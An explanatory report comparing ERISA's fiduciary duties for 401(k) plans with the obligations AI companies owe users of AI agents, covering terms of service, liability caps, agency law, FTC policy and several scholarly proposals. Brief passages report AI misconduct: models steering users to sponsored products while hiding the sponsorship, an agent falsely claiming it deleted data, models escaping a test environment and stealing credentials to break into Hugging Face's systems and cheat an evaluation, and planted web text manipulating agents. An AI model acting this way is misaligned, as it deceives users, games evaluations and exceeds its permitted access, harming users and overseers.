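Any larger benefit would come from lower fees at plans that nobody has sued. According to the Investment Company Institute, the average fee that 401(k) participants paid on stock mutual funds fell from about 0.77 percent in 2000 to about 0.26 percent in 2024, which saves about $510 a year on a $100,000 balance. But the average for all investors in such funds also fell, from about 0.99 percent to about 0.40 percent. That was a slightly larger drop in percentage points, though a smaller one proportionally, and most of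 the investors outside 401(k) plans had no ERISA fiduciary choosing their funds.

Ayres and Curtis noticed the same parallel in earlier data and suggested that investors might simply be moving to index funds. The figures may understate what committees have achieved, because they leave out the collective trusts that many large plans now use. These trusts work much like mutual funds but often cost less. Fear of lawsuits and the bargaining power of large plans could both be reasons for the move to them.

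Comparing fees before and after a lawsuit would not show whether the duty protects savers, because lawyers look for plans with high fees, which have the most room to fall. There is also no good comparison group of savers without the duty, since ERISA has covered nearly all private workplace plans for fifty years. The closest is public-school teachers, whose retirement plans ERISA does not cover. Many of those plans have sold teachers expensive annuities, which suggests the duty does some good, but teachers' plans also differ from private ones in how salespeople reach workers and in what state law requires.

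Lawsuits also raise costs for employers that did nothing wrong. As excessive-fee cases multiplied around 2020, insurers raised premiums and required many large employers to pay the first several million dollars of a claim. Poindexter, writing on an insurance seller's blog, expects *Anderson* to affect the price of this insurance more than any regulatory development of the past decade. Employers could have put the money they spent on premiums and defense into matching contributions, though they would not necessarily have given it to workers.

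Employers also complain that fear of lawsuits makes every menu look the same. A committee is hard to criticize if it offers the same cheap index funds as everyone else, but it may have to defend anything different in court. Intel's lawyers defended such differences in a brief quoted in PLANADVISER's *Intel Urges SCOTUS to Use Apples to Apples Benchmark in ERISA Case*: "ERISA embraces such variation; it does not punish it."

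The complaint is plausible, but the harm is probably small for most savers. Limited variety cost the average participant 0.06 percent a year in 2010, while higher fund fees on the menu cost 0.38 percent. Many savers would therefore have been better off with a menu of similar, cheap funds. These figures cover mutual funds, so they don't measure whether workers lose out when committees avoid private equity or hedge funds. Intel's workers say they lost money because their committee invested in such funds.

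## What do AI companies owe their users under present law?

US law gives the user of an AI agent no equivalent of ERISA's fiduciary duty. A company's obligations depend mainly on its own terms of service, which make the user responsible for nearly everything the agent does. The law on agency, electronic contracts and consumer protection gives users some further protection, but they can invoke the most useful rule against the shop that sold the goods, not the AI company.

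### What the terms of service provide

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Users must set appropriate limits, review the agent's actions and monitor their accounts. If a payment goes wrong, they must raise it with the bank or payment provider. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) also make users responsible for all of an agent's actions, with a warning that these may not "operate as you intended". Google's help page for its browser agent, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, extends the user's responsibility to "mistakes and unexpected results like purchases".

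These terms go further than section 404(c) because they make the user responsible both for giving a bad instruction and for the agent's failure to follow a good one. LaRue, by contrast, could sue over instructions that his employer had allegedly failed to carry out.

The companies also warn users not to rely on the product. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to check output before using it. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) quotes a Google clause that tells users not to rely on its services for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice. Anthropic tells users not to rely on its product's answers or actions without independently confirming that they are accurate. This is reasonable advice for a chatbot's answers, but a user who checks every step an agent takes may gain little from delegating the task.

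OpenAI and Anthropic provide their services "as is", meaning that they do not promise the product will work. Both companies and Google also cap their liability. The figures for Google come from ConductAtlas' *Liability Cap and Exclusions*, an automated summary of Google's terms.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap (whichever is greater) | $100 or 12 months' fees | $100 or 6 months' fees | $200 or 12 months' fees |
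| Free user | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| User who has paid $20 a month for a year | $240 | $120 | $240 |
| User who has paid $200 a month for a year | $2,400 | $1,200 | $2,400 |

These amounts are maximums, and a user must first establish that the company owes anything. OpenAI excludes indirect and consequential losses. Anthropic excludes direct losses too. Read literally, its terms would therefore leave no losses for its cap to limit. Anthropic also requires consumers to cover its costs if their use of the service leads to a claim against it, while OpenAI requires this only of businesses. All of these limits apply only as far as the law permits, and Google's cap does not apply to gross negligence or willful misconduct.

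OpenAI requires users to arbitrate disputes unless they opt out within 30 days of creating an account, and it bans class actions. If the same lawyers bring 25 or more similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration firm groups them into batches of up to 50. Users may still take individual claims to a small claims court. Anthropic has no arbitration clause or class action ban, but requires users to sue in San Francisco. A user in Maine with a $120 claim might prefer OpenAI's arbitration, which normally takes place by video. For thousands of users with the same complaint, Anthropic's terms are much better because they allow class actions, which matter to these users for the same reason they matter to pension savers.

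Most users probably do not know which arrangement they have accepted. Birhane (2026), which examines the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's perspective, notes that people generally do not understand such agreements well.

ERISA would not allow most of this. Under section 410, an employer could not cap its liability for an imprudent investment menu at $100. But that section protects only people who are owed a fiduciary duty.

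### When a company becomes a legal agent

Without a statute, a person usually acquires a fiduciary duty by becoming someone's agent in the legal sense. *Agents Aren't Agents* (2026), a position paper on agency law and AI, sets out the elements of that relationship: the principal shows that the agent is to act on their behalf, the agent consents, and the principal keeps the right to control what the agent does. When a homeowner hires a broker to sell a house, the homeowner is the principal and the broker is an agent who owes loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure. The homeowner is also bound by what the broker agrees with a buyer, within the authority the homeowner gave.

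Software cannot be an agent in this sense because it cannot consent to a legal relationship, owns no property from which to pay damages, and has no license to lose. Programming it to behave loyally does not give it a legal duty.

The company behind the software can be a legal agent, but supplying a product is not enough to make it one. A firm that sells accounting software, for example, has not agreed to do its customers' accounts. Agency also requires that the user have a right of control, which is a problem with an AI agent because the developer's rules override the user's instructions when the two conflict. A human broker may also refuse an illegal order, but does not usually work under standing orders from someone other than the client.

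*Agents Aren't Agents* gives two examples to show when a company that offers an AI agent might be its user's legal agent. An airline does not represent a traveler who asks its AI agent for a flight under $300, because the traveler is still its customer. A hypothetical literary agency that uses AI to pitch authors' books to publishers could well be the authors' legal agent, because it has undertaken to represent them. A general-purpose shopping agent falls between these cases.

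The terms of service do not entirely settle what AI companies owe their users. In April 2026, Greenwood surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. None accepted fiduciary duties, but none expressly denied an agency relationship. OpenAI's business agreement does deny one. Legal software vendors often accept a limited agency role, because lawyers could otherwise lose the confidentiality of what they share with the software. An AI company could therefore agree to act as its users' agent, but the large developers have chosen not to in their consumer terms.

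Courts have begun to consider agency claims against AI vendors. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), one court let discrimination claims against Workday, a human resources software company, proceed on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. That theory helps rejected job applicants, but it does much less for a customer who claims the vendor owed them loyalty.

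### Whether trust can create the duty

Courts can also find a fiduciary relationship where nobody agreed to one. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), Marks argues that courts should do this for some AI services, case by case, and that they need no new legislation to do so. A court would look at how the company marketed and designed the system, how the system presented itself in conversation, and how users relied on it.

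Marks argues that AI systems sold as advisers, therapists or companions have three things that fiduciary law has always required: a defined purpose, real delegation by the user and a vulnerability that comes from trust. Social networks and other digital platforms lack these, which in Marks's view is why the older idea of treating them as "information fiduciaries" failed. The deployer of an AI system would owe its users duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality, but only within the scope of what the system undertook to do. Standard terms of service could not remove these duties.

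*Silicon Agents* (McCullagh, 2026) concludes from the law of the United Kingdom, Australia and the United States that AI systems cannot be agents, fiduciaries or trustees, because they have no legal personality and so cannot assent to anything, take on a fiduciary's obligations, hold property or bear responsibility. McCullagh considers "AI agent" a technological label that misdescribes the systems' legal status.

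The two arguments are compatible. McCullagh's reasons rule out a duty owed by the software, while Marks wants to impose one on the company that deployed it. A company has legal personality and assets, so McCullagh's reasoning about personality does not protect it. A harder objection to Marks is that a company which has told users in writing not to rely on its product can say it never accepted their trust. Marks answers that companies should not be able to use their marketing to invite the level of trust owed to a fiduciary and then disclaim it in the small print.

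That answer is persuasive for a service advertised as a personal financial adviser that secretly takes commissions on what it recommends. It is weaker for a general assistant that buys the wrong printer. The mistake involves no disloyalty, so the user would have to rely on the duty of care, which Marks would measure by what the system was built to do and can do. Marks is proposing how courts should apply existing doctrine, and a user who sued on this theory today would be taking a considerable risk.

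### Undoing a mistaken purchase

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that 49 states have adopted, offers a more concrete protection. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each step. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that such programs can form binding contracts even when no human looks at the deal. A user therefore cannot get out of a purchase merely because software made it.

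Under an exception in Section 10(b), an individual who makes a mistake in dealing with another party's electronic agent may cancel the transaction if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must notify the other party promptly on learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. Companies cannot remove this right by contract, though they can remove almost all of a user's other rights that way.

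A user who wants two printer cartridges at $40 each but types "20" by accident can cancel the $800 order if the shop's system accepted it without showing a summary. The user loses that right if the system showed "20 cartridges, $800" and the user clicked to confirm.

The rule is harder to apply when the user typed "2" and the user's own AI agent ordered 20. The section refers to an error by the individual, so a court would have to treat the agent's error as the user's. The Future of Privacy Forum reads the rule as covering purchases by shopping agents. That seems sensible, because a person who is bound by a program's actions should also benefit from the rule on errors. But the shop may have displayed an order summary that the agent clicked through without showing it to the user. The shop and the user would then disagree about whether the user had been given an opportunity to correct the order.

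Even when section 10(b) applies, it only undoes the sale, so the shop returns the money and the AI company pays nothing. The rule still gives AI companies a reason to ask for confirmation before buying, since shops will not want orders that customers can cancel. Confirmation does not seem hard to build in. When Greenwood ran GPT-4o mini, an old and small OpenAI model, under a written contract of fiduciary duties, the model met the test based on section 10(b) in all 47 scenarios. The scenarios were hand-picked, so this shows only that a model can follow such an instruction.

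### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, as Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

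The policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 confirms that AI products are not exempt. It targets companies that manipulate their systems' behavior "contrary to reasonable consumer expectations". A company would be an obvious candidate if it advertised an agent as finding the lowest price but had it quietly favor shops that paid the company. If the agent simply misread an instruction, the statement would not apply unless the company had exaggerated the agent's reliability.

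Discussing liability for AI agents at a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they had wills of their own. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool (quoted in Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). He added that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, audit trails later showed the systems following someone's instructions (Hennis, 2026, *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*).

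Ferguson was talking mainly about agents that had escaped their developers' test environments, where the developer had given the instruction. Applied to a shopping agent, the same principle could make the user responsible. It also does not cover the case that matters most to users, when the tool does something other than what they told it to do. Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need detailed logs of who authorized what to withstand FTC scrutiny. Keeping such logs is wise, but Ferguson's remark at a conference does not set a legal standard.

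Ferguson's record on developers' liability is mixed. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson dissented from an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, arguing that the FTC should not penalize a developer for how others might misuse a general-purpose tool. The FTC withdrew the order in 2025, under Ferguson's leadership. In April 2026, Ferguson told lawmakers that the FTC should not be an overarching regulator of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). By the end of September, the FTC had opened a formal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic that reportedly covers their safety controls for agents.

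Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act themselves, whatever the FTC decides. They can complain to the agency, or sue under a state consumer protection law if their state has a suitable one.

### What a user can recover today

Suppose a user who has paid $20 a month for a year tells an agent to buy a laptop for under $800. The agent buys one for $1,500 without asking for confirmation.

The shop is the best place to start. If section 10(b) applies and the user returns the laptop unused, the shop must refund the full $1,500. If section 10(b) does not apply, the refund depends on the shop's return policy, and a 15 percent restocking fee would cost the user $225. The bank is less likely to help. Card rules protect customers against unauthorized charges, but this user gave the agent the card and told it to buy a laptop, so the bank may well consider the charge authorized.

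To recover the $225 from the developer, the user needs a legal claim that the contract does not bar. Negligence and product liability are possible in principle, and PYMNTS notes that a California law in force since January 2026 stops companies from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. But that law does not create a duty where none existed, and courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in such cases. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after December 8, 2026, compensates for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, according to Hennis, so it would not help the user either.

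The user's strongest claim would be that the company misled them, for instance by advertising that the agent never exceeds a spending limit. If the claim succeeded and the court enforced the liability cap, OpenAI or Google could owe the full $225, because their caps would be $240. Anthropic's cap would be $120, leaving the user $105 short. A court might refuse to enforce a cap or disclaimer that it found unconscionable, meaning grossly one-sided and imposed on someone with no real chance to negotiate. Few people would hire a lawyer over $225, so the realistic options are small claims court or asking the company for a refund.

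## Who wants AI developers to be fiduciaries, and who objects?

Most people who want AI companies to be fiduciaries worry about an agent that secretly works for someone other than its user. The mistaken $1,500 laptop is a different problem, because that agent got an instruction wrong. Some critics doubt a company can be loyal to users while it earns money by steering them, and others think better engineering would protect users more reliably than a new legal duty. Neither side has said much about who should bear a loss that follows from the user's own choice.

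### Information fiduciaries

In 2016, Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed treating online companies as "information fiduciaries". In their paper *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues summarize Balkin's argument that companies that collect and use vast amounts of personal data should owe duties like those of a financial adviser who handles clients' assets. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later developed the idea into a duty of loyalty for digital platforms, which they thought would address the companies' power over users better than privacy notices that people click through.

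Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen published the best-known criticism in 2019. Their first objection was that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. If a social network makes money by holding users' attention and selling it to advertisers, loyalty to users would mean protecting them from the business that pays the shareholders. Khan and Pozen wrote that a fiduciary with such opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction", which Kolt (2025) quotes in *Governing AI Agents*.

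One reply is that directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be more profitable, so a statutory duty to users would limit what they may do for shareholders, much as wage laws do. According to *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), duties to patients and clients in health care and finance coexist with duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. Similarly, ERISA requires whoever chooses the funds for Lockheed's 401(k) plan to act solely for the workers, even though Lockheed has shareholders.

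ERISA also shows the limits of this reply. Lockheed can run a retirement plan loyally without changing how it sells aircraft. In *Pegram*, by contrast, a fiduciary duty would have threatened the physicians' entire business model. An AI company that charges a flat subscription is more like Lockheed, and one that depends on commissions from shops is more like the physicians' organization in *Pegram*. The objection therefore applies most strongly to the companies whose users most need protection.

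Khan and Pozen also found the duty vague. It is hard to say what loyalty would require of a platform with a billion users who want different things. Balkin argued in 2020 that, at such a scale, serving all users may amount to serving the public, but that makes the duty even vaguer. The duty is easier to define for AI agents. Cheong and colleagues note that people routinely give agents specific tasks, which they rarely gave the older platforms. A court can compare the result with an instruction such as "book the cheapest refundable room near the station".

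Finally, the critics worried that lawmakers who had made a company promise loyalty might feel less need to break it up or ban its worst practices. Supporters answer, correctly, that a country can do both, but legislatures have limited time and companies would surely prefer the gentler option. Congress has since passed neither a general duty of loyalty nor a comprehensive privacy law, so nobody knows whether passing one would have kept it from passing the other.

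### The Stanford proposal

The brief by Genasci Smith and colleagues applies the idea to AI agents. Stanford's institute for AI research and policy, HAI, published it on August 25, 2026. One of its main examples is Amazon's "Buy for Me", an agent that buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. In May 2026, Amazon made it part of a broader shopping agent that draws on a customer's purchase history. Customers do not learn how the agent weighs Amazon's interests against theirs.

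The brief infers a risk from Amazon's incentives but does not show that the agent steers anyone. Models will steer users, though, if a company sets them up to. Cheong and colleagues describe an experiment by Addison Wu and others in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would place at least four obligations on an agent's developer and deployer:

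- disclose commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent's decisions;
- keep the agent from steering users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that "materially undermine" users' interests;
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else;
- obtain the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, or before acting in sensitive areas such as financial services.

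The companies, not the software, would owe these duties, and only when an agent they control acts with authority that a user has delegated. The duties would cover only the delegated task. Under this framework, a travel company would owe no duty when its chatbot answered a question about Rome, but it would once its agent started booking a hotel for the user.

Suppose the agent books three nights at an affiliated hotel for $230 a night when a better one costs $200. The user loses $90, and if the hotel pays a 15 percent commission, the company earns $103.50. Telling the user about the commission would satisfy the first obligation but not the second. The proposal rightly includes both, because a user who never sees the cheaper hotel can do little with the disclosure. But the word "materially" leaves room for steering that costs the user $5. The proposed duty is therefore weaker than the ERISA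 rule that inspired it, which requires fiduciaries to act solely in participants' interest and has no such allowance.

Genasci Smith and colleagues doubt that courts would impose the duty under existing agency law, because users lack enough direct control over an agent. Unlike Marks, they therefore want a new statute, modeled on ERISA's "to the extent" wording. They would begin with already regulated fields, such as health care and finance. That may be politically sensible, but it would leave out shopping and hotel bookings, which provide the clearest examples of the problem in their brief.

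The brief borrows only ERISA's functional definition of a fiduciary. It does not discuss section 404(c), or whether a user's choice should shift any of the loss. This omission matters most for the fourth obligation. Suppose a financial agent proposes moving $10,000 into a risky fund, the user approves, and the fund loses 40 percent. The company has obtained consent, as the framework requires, but the framework does not settle who bears the $4,000 loss. Under section 404(c), the user's approval would not normally free the company from liability if it had concealed material facts about the fund.

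The authors do not expect private lawsuits to achieve much on their own, since users cannot see the steering and each loses little. ERISA enforcement has the same weakness in small plans. The authors therefore also propose verifiable digital identities for agents, a federal privacy law, and a requirement that companies report harmful incidents to the FTC.

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, proposed in June 2026, has some of these features. It would have agent providers register with the FTC, which would keep a list of trusted providers that meet basic privacy and security standards. The draft also prohibits an agent from behaving in ways that benefit it "to the detriment of the user", which comes close to a duty of loyalty without using the word "fiduciary".

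Warner's draft would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop credentials that expire after a set time and can be revoked by users. A shop could use these to check who controls an agent and what the user has authorized. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that nothing in the draft makes companies adopt the standard, and they suggest making adoption a condition of registration. In late August 2026, the bill was still a discussion draft, and its future in the Senate was uncertain.

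### Can a design amount to a promise?

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that many developers already owe users fiduciary duties because of how they design their products. Lange, a philosopher, intends these duties to guide how a company organizes itself, so a breach would not by itself entitle a user to damages.

The argument starts from three features of long-term use. The developer keeps deciding how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes. Users cannot protect themselves against those decisions because they have no access to the training or internal tests. They also come to rely on the developer's judgment as they share more about themselves and build habits around the product.

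Lange accepts that discretion over someone's central interests does not create a fiduciary. Employers have it over their workers and are not the workers' fiduciaries. What makes the difference is an undertaking, meaning an express or implied commitment to act in another person's interest, on which that person reasonably relies. Developers make one through design, Lange argues, when they build an assistant for advice, support or companionship that expresses concern for the user and invites trust. Four duties follow:

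- **Loyalty** forbids the developer to put its own interests ahead of users' interests. A company that shapes its assistant's replies to keep people talking, because longer use brings in revenue, is in breach even if nobody is harmed.
- **Care** requires informed judgment, including an effort to discover harms that users cannot see. A user may not notice delusional beliefs growing over weeks of conversation, but the company might detect the pattern across many accounts.
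- **Good faith** limits the purposes for which the developer may change a product that people already depend on.
- **Candour** requires the developer to tell users important facts at the start and to warn them of important changes later.

The claim that a product's design can amount to an undertaking by the company needs more support than it gets. A good car salesperson is attentive and remembers the customer's children, but the customer knows that the dealer pays the commission. A friendly manner counts as a commitment only if something about the product gives users reason to believe that the company has taken their side. Presenting an assistant as "your personal financial adviser" probably does that, but making a general-purpose assistant polite may not.

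Lange judges the strength of the undertaking by what the system is for, how much personal information it invites, and how long people are meant to use it. The last two mainly measure reliance, which can exist without any promise of loyalty. People keep ten years of correspondence with an email provider and rely on it heavily, but few think the provider has agreed to put their interests first. On Lange's test, a general-purpose assistant would qualify if someone used it for months, customized it and entrusted it with personal details, as many regular users of the leading chatbots do.

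There is also some tension in how the argument treats an assistant's words. Lange calls it misrepresentation when companion apps express lasting commitment to users, because the developer may change the companion's personality or shut it down. But if an assistant's warm words can misstate what the company will do, they are weak evidence of what the company has undertaken. The best answer is that the law often holds people to what their conduct led others reasonably to believe, and it would be odd if a company could escape a duty by proving that its own product had misled the customer.

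But on that reasoning, a company would owe no duty if its assistant clearly and repeatedly told users it was not on their side. Cheong and colleagues want companies to say almost exactly this, including that their agents are not fiduciaries and owe no loyalty. That would at least warn users, but a duty that a company can avoid by changing what its product says is much easier to escape than ERISA's, which depends on what a person does.

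Where the duties do apply, they are strict. A developer must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. Otherwise it must neutralize the conflict, for example by separating the staff who pursue growth from those who decide how the assistant treats people. If it can do neither, Lange says, it must stop the conflicted activity. ERISA is more tolerant, since it lets an employer run a plan despite having interests opposed to those of the participants, as long as it acts solely in their interest when making fiduciary decisions.

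Lange thinks a developer would breach its duty of good faith if it made its assistant challenge users more often because it believed this was good for them. This would be a breach even if the developer announced the change in advance and expected to lose business, because users never agreed to let the company decide what was good for them. Yet Lange also thinks that flattering users violates candour, so a developer might have to make a very similar change to stop the flattery. The two changes differ in the developer's reasons, so Lange wants companies to record their reasons and submit them to review.

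Lange's duties and the Stanford framework protect different people. Someone who asks an assistant for advice every day for a year, but never has it carry out a task, might be protected by Lange's duties but would fall outside the Stanford framework. A first-time user who tells an agent to buy health insurance would be covered by the Stanford framework but might not be protected by Lange's duties. A legislature that wanted to protect both users would need to combine the two tests.

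### Divided control and failed deterrence

Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot be agents in the legal sense. Agency law is based on one person acting for another, but several parties shape what an AI agent does: the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the firm that built the agent around it, and the user.

When an AI travel agent books an overpriced hotel, the cause could be a bias from training, a hidden instruction from the travel firm, or text someone planted on a website to manipulate the software. The travel firm was clearly disloyal only if it gave the instruction. Without internal logs, outsiders cannot tell whether a company was careless, reckless, or making a deliberate trade-off. Holding every company in the chain liable could punish some that had little control over the result.

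Their other main point is that the threats that keep a human broker honest don't deter software. A cheated client may be able to take the broker's money, license and reputation, but software has none of these to lose. An agent completely loyal to its user would also be unsafe, since it might ignore its developer's safety rules whenever the user asked.

The point about deterrence is correct, but Lange, Marks and the Stanford authors want to put the duty on companies, which have money and reputations to lose. Cheong and colleagues themselves look favorably on statutes that regulate firms, such as the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which imposes fiduciary duties on advisory firms and coordinates their responsibilities with those of brokers and custodians. They also suggest shifting the burden of proof to companies that hold the evidence. Their paper is therefore a better argument against relying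 on old agency law than against passing a new statute.

Some of their evidence would also worry a legislature. One agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, but it had only removed them from a stored file and could still read them in the current session. Agents working on the same coding task used up to 30 times as many tokens (the units of text companies usually charge for) on some runs as on others. A company can hardly promise full and accurate disclosure if its product cannot report what it has done or predict what it will cost. Agents are improving quickly, so these faults may not last.

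The lack of a professional standard for AI agents may last longer. Brokers have exams, professional codes and a long record of lawsuits, so courts can ask what a careful broker would have done.

### Engineering instead of duties

Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, warn that companies may try to avoid responsibility by treating software as if it were a person who works for someone. When an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument, but other companies may try it.

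Desai and Riedl would rather use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve. AI agents usually reach banks, shops and other services through an application programming interface (API), which lets programs exchange requests. The service can demand a verified account, limit the number of requests and refuse suspicious ones. Developers also train models to turn down harmful instructions. Desai and Riedl argue that together these measures already prevent much of what legal scholars fear.

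That confidence looks excessive, because account checks offer less protection against software that can steal credentials. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, stolen credentials and broken into the internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

On loyalty, Desai and Riedl are closer to supporters of fiduciary duties than their criticism suggests. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but Desai and Riedl point out that a helpful agent can still be disloyal. In their example, a user asks for a phonograph for under $450, and the agent buys one for $350 when another shop sells the same model for $300. The agent may have chosen the first shop because of values it acquired in training, or because the shop pays the agent's company a commission. Desai and Riedl want developers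 to train for loyalty and disclosure as well, as they also propose in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025).

It is less clear why a company would do this voluntarily. Desai and Riedl mention an AI shopping service, Daydream, that takes a 20 percent commission. At that rate, a company would earn $70 on the $350 phonograph, which costs the user $50 more than necessary, so training the preference away would lose the company money. They also raise the possibility of a safe harbor for companies whose systems pass rigorous tests, perhaps including a test for conflicts of interest. That would be a real incentive, and ERISA's rules on certified computer models show that something similar can work in theory. But a safe harbor is valuable only to a company that could otherwise be liable, so this part of the engineering solution depends on a legal duty.

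### Kolt's middle position

Kolt agrees with the advocates that users need a broad duty of loyalty, because users may not know about an agent's conflicts of interest and cannot write instructions that cover every way it might act against them. But Kolt also shares many of the sceptics' doubts about the usual ways of keeping agents loyal. Profit-sharing does not motivate software, and giving an agent a financial interest of its own would create the kind of conflict the law is meant to prevent. People cannot watch everything a fast agent does, and using other AI systems to watch it means relying on software that has similar faults.

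Kolt also rejects "single-minded loyalty" to the user as the goal, partly because one company may serve people on both sides of a deal. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, both from the same developer, negotiate over a used car. The buyer will pay up to $9,000 and the seller will accept $7,000. The developer cannot owe both the buyer and the seller the best possible price. It could still keep each side's limit secret from the other, which may be the most that loyalty can require here. The usual solution in agency law is to get everyone's consent, but Kolt thinks this would be impractical for a system with millions of users.

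Kolt would assign liability mainly according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Kolt also suggests adapting the rule that makes an employer liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent. Under such a rule, the companies that design and deploy AI agents would have a duty close to the one ERISA fiduciaries keep after workers have chosen their investments. Desai and Riedl complain that Kolt's proposals are too general for engineers to know what to build. That is fair, but a court could apply a rule about negligent supervision without specifying the code.

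Agency law also holds agents with special skills to a higher standard, and Kolt worries about applying that rule to AI. If specialized AI agents had to meet a higher standard, large developers might offer only general-purpose ones and leave tax or medical agents to smaller firms with less money for safety. ERISA's approach could avoid this problem, because it holds even an amateur to the standard of someone who knows the work. A general-purpose agent that prepared a tax return would then have to meet the same standard as one sold only for taxes.

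## Who in an AI service stands where the plan fiduciary stands?

An employer that picks an AI assistant for its staff comes closest to the position of a 401(k) plan's fiduciaries. A developer that offers its own agent to the public is furthest from it. This makes it harder to justify applying ERISA's rules to developers, because the rules fit best when an employer has chosen the assistant, which is also when users least need their protection.

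The committee that selects the funds in a 401(k) plan chooses among other firms' products for workers it does not charge. It usually earns nothing extra when a worker picks one fund over another, and it can drop a fund that performs poorly. Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the same duty on developer and deployer, without asking which of them, like the committee, chooses among other firms' products.

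| | Makes the product? | Earns more from some of the user's choices? | Can switch to a rival's product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 401(k) committee | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Employer choosing an assistant for staff | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Deployer using another company's model | Partly | Often | Yes, at some cost |
| Developer offering its own agent | Yes | Sometimes | Hardly |

### Employer, deployer or developer

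A company that compares several AI assistants and buys subscriptions to one for its employees is doing almost exactly what a plan committee does. The developer is in the position of a mutual fund company, which ERISA does not treat as a fiduciary merely because a plan buys its shares. That exclusion is acceptable because the Investment Company Act of 1940 already regulates mutual funds. No comparable US statute governs how AI agents treat their users, so copying the exclusion would free developers from fiduciary duty without replacing it.

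The employer's staff also have less to lose than pension savers, because they use the assistant mainly for the employer's business. If it overpays for a work trip, the employer loses the money. Staff need a fiduciary's protection mostly when they use the assistant for their own affairs.

Like a plan fiduciary, a travel firm that builds a booking assistant on another company's model chooses an outside product and can replace it. But the firm sells the service to the people it is choosing for, and it may take commissions from hotels. Its customers rarely know which model they are using, let alone choose it.

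Lange would divide responsibility between developer and deployer according to control, an approach close to ERISA's "to the extent" wording. Whoever sets the goals of training would owe loyalty in setting them, and whoever controls monitoring and updates would owe care and good faith. Companies that share control would share the duties. The travel firm would be responsible for an instruction to prefer its partners, and the developer for a preference that came from training. If the firm had downloaded an open-weight model (one that anyone can run and modify) and retrained it, then by the same reasoning the firm would probably be responsible for nearly everything, although Lange leaves the treatment of such models open.

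A developer that offers its own agent does not select among products, and like a carmaker, it is not expected to recommend a competitor's. A plan committee that never looked at competing funds would clearly be at legal risk. But some plan fiduciaries are in much the same position as the developer.

### Fund companies that choose their own funds

Mutual fund companies often put their own funds in their employees' 401(k) plans. ERISA's rules against self-dealing would normally prohibit this, since the company both picks the funds and collects the fees. In 1977, the Labor Department allowed it through Prohibited Transaction Exemption 77-3 (PTE 77-3), which covers only plans for employees of the fund, its investment adviser, its main distributor or their affiliates. The plan may not pay a sales commission, and its other dealings with the company must be on terms at least as favorable as the fund's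 other shareholders get.

The exemption does not remove the duties of prudence and loyalty. The Department of Labor's *Advisory Opinion 1998-06A* (1998) gives the example of a company that puts its employees' savings into its own fund as seed money to help market it. The fiduciary would be liable for any resulting loss even if the exemption covered the purchase. The opinion answered a question from Federated Investors, now called Federated Hermes, which faces a proposed class action that accuses it of using its employees' plan to prop up its own weak funds. A federal judge in Pennsylvania has let most of the case proceed, according to Law360's *Federated Hermes Can't Evade 401(k) Self-Dealing Claims*.

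The First Circuit examined such a plan in *Brotherston v. Putnam Investments* (Kayatta, 2018). From November 2009 through January 2016, Putnam's committee chose only Putnam funds for the menu, and employees could invest in other companies' funds only through a brokerage account. Putnam's investment staff monitored the funds, but the trial court found that the committee had made no independent investigation. The committee had not removed any fund for poor performance, even when a Putnam affiliate rated some of them "fail".

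The plan document required the committee to include Putnam's funds, but both sides accepted, for the purposes of the case, that this did not excuse the committee from the duty of prudence. The trial court found Putnam's fees reasonable, partly because outside investors bought the same funds, and the First Circuit let that finding stand. A developer could similarly argue that its fees were reasonable if its agent sold well to businesses that were free to buy another.

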